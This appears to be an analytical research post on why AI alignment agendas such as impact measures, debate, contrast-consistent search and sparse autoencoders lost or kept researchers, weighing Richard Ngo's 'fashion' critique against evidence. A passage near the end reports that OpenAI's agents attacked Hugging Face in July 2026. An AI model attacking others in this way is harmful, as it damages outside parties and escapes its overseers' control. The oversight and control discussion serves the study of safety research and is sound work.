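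Ngo's main example is the "overhang" argument, which Christiano used when he said that holding back RLHF would make later progress more abrupt. People used it to defend speeding up algorithms, investment or public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limit is always whatever no safety researcher has yet decided to work on. He recalls Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help with an overhang of computing power. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add to that computing power, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives.

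Of the four agendas in the table, Ngo's history is most relevant to debate. Its inventors had presented RLHF as a step towards debate and similar methods, but he thinks the engineering immediately became disconnected from the theory. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither went far. According to a passage Ngo quotes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Irving reproduced "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI, for his new colleagues at DeepMind when he was pressing the company to take language models seriously.

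Irving was therefore building language models before Barnes and Christiano published the problem of obfuscated arguments in December 2020, as we would expect if he had left debate to follow fashion. But debate needed language models that could argue, and Irving later returned to the theory and helped design two new debate protocols, which someone following fashion would have had little reason to do.

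Ngo also infers bad faith from a change of position. Researchers at the leading companies argued that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than reinforcement learning, and then trained those models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This is weak evidence of insincerity, because a person can consistently believe that training a model on human text and then applying a little reinforcement learning is safer than training an agent by trial and error from the start.

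Fashion can also spread without money. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, one commenter said that Redwood took up AI control for reasons particular to itself and to the moment. The commenter thought many junior researchers copied the topic without understanding those reasons and partly wasted their time. In the commenter's view, small grants and training programmes had pushed them to start building within days, when they might have done better to spend six weeks reading.

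In 2023, Gavin noticed that interpretability was easy to enter and offered plenty of ready-made projects. He guessed, with low confidence, that it already had enough people. A field like that can keep producing papers for some time after its leaders have lost confidence in the method.

Jan Kulveit, of a Prague group that studies complex systems of AI agents, gave an example of the opposite incentive. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. It published none of this and continued its theoretical work. He said the group got almost no credit for holding back and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026. This is one group's explanation of its own difficulties, but restraint seems to have hurt the group.

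### Replies to Ngo

Sam Marks answered the charge of following fashion in his reply to *What just happened?*. He argued that researchers who rely on their own sense of what counts as deep progress are more likely to fall for intellectual fads, and that practical tests help to sort real insights from illusory ones. Ngo replied that asking whether a method works gives very little information, and cited Darwin, who was fascinated by birds and beetles that others found mundane. He added that his praise for interpretability did not extend to SAEs. DeepMind's test on harmful requests favours Marks's argument, because a practical comparison helped to change the minds of people who had spent years on SAEs.

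Another commenter thought honest disagreement explained more than motivated reasoning. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research will worry less about making those systems more capable, and can reach that view without a hidden motive. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, moved the other way, leaving OpenAI for ARC, a small theory group. Ngo replied that the rewards of working at a big AI company diminish after a few years, so such departures do not contradict his account. But if both staying and leaving fit his account, career moves are not evidence for or against it.

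Prestige also depends on the audience. One reader found far more talks and podcasts by Ngo on YouTube than by Scott Garrabrant, first author on the logical induction paper, and concluded that the community values people who have worked at AI companies. Another, who organises private events, said that working at an AI company damages a person's reputation in his circle, where Garrabrant is very well respected. A third pointed out that Ngo has gained status and approval by criticising the field, so he may be following incentives himself.

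The most useful proposal in Ngo's post is that people should state which beliefs a decision depends on, and say publicly when one of those beliefs turns out to be false or when they change their minds. If the researchers behind impact measures had done this in 2018, it would be much easier to tell why they left.

### Whether present methods are good enough

Some researchers may have lost interest in older agendas because they thought the field no longer needed them, a view Transformer reported on in early 2026. In 2019, leading AI researchers were still debating whether an AI system could be made to understand human values. Language models now learn much of that understanding from their training text.

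Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his safety job in December 2025, argued that developers can survive many alignment failures and learn from them. He thought no new model would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because training is expensive and progress has been smooth. Jan Leike agreed that Anthropic could improve its safeguards step by step with each model. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, said that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

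If Garriga-Alonso is right, a researcher could sensibly drop debate even though no experiment had refuted it. But Leike also told Transformer that researchers were "still doing alignment 'on easy mode'" because models were not yet really superhuman, and Greenblatt expected many methods to start failing once models were far beyond human ability. Debate and eliciting latent knowledge were attempts to deal with such models, so the success of present methods on weaker ones is a poor reason to think those agendas unnecessary.

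Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had a different objection. He believed safe AI was possible but that companies would not build it without regulation, since they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt likewise thought the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, but neither point is about whether a particular method works.

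These interviews took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A commenter on *What just happened?* argued that companies fix visible problems once they have incidents like this one. On that view, safety researchers gain little by solving such problems early and should work instead on problems that are harder to see and less profitable to solve. This argument supports continuing some older agendas even while present methods improve.

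### Impact measures

Impact measures most likely declined mainly because their setting became obsolete (about 65% confidence), and almost certainly not because of a decisive negative result (about 95% confidence). Krakovna was at DeepMind when she proposed relative reachability, and Arb Research still lists her there in 2025, so money and employer prestige don't explain her change of mind.

Turner's case is less clear. In 2022 he wrote that a new approach had made his older ideas look worse, but someone following fashion might say the same. He did not explain the mismatch with language models until 2024. Researchers would have moved to language models at about the same time whether their older work had become obsolete or they were following fashion, so the dates don't show which explanation is right. Overman and Bayati adapted Turner's penalty in 2026, when AI agents that act in the world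 had again become common, which slightly favours obsolescence. Interest in restrained agents also survived in other forms. The 2025 review estimates that 10 to 50 people work on mild optimisation, the approach that Abram Demski had preferred to impact measures in 2019.

### Debate

It is about 85% likely that Barnes and Christiano lost confidence in debate because of evidence rather than fashion. They described in detail the obstacle that changed their view of the method.

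Obfuscated arguments explain less of the quiet period that followed. If they had been the only obstacle, interest should have returned after someone found an answer to them. Researchers instead returned in 2023 and 2024, as models became able to argue, before prover-estimator debate offered an answer in 2025. A partial theoretical answer also appeared in 2023, which makes the order of events harder to interpret. The lack of suitable models and the dispersal of the original team were probably more important (about 70% confidence). Ngo may be right that commercial work on RLHF drew people away, but his history does not show how many of them would otherwise have worked on debate.

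### Contrast-consistent search

CCS is the clearest case of a decline driven by evidence (about 85% confidence). A team that had wanted to use the method published the main critique within about a year of its release, and later tests on harder data found similar failures. Improved versions are more reliable but do not solve the problem of deciding which direction represents truth, so researchers do not yet have a reason to return in large numbers. Confidence is not higher because there is no separate count of CCS papers and there are few public statements from people who stopped working on it.

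Fashion is a better explanation of the rise of contrast-consistent search. Many people wanted to work on it, but few of those Emmons spoke to had mentioned the contrast pairs.

### Sparse autoencoders

DeepMind based its decision on evidence rather than fashion (about 90% confidence). The team tested SAEs itself before deciding, and it changed its goals for interpretability partly because SAEs had not shown the advantage it expected.

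The field as a whole had not declined by the end of 2025. Arb Research's list of critiques includes *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, yet the number of papers suggests that many researchers kept working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Some had good reasons, such as using SAEs to look for unexpected behaviour. Others may have continued because the tools and ready-made projects were already there, which would make fashion one reason the agenda persisted. Confidence in that last explanation is low, about 40%, because nobody has asked these researchers why they stayed.
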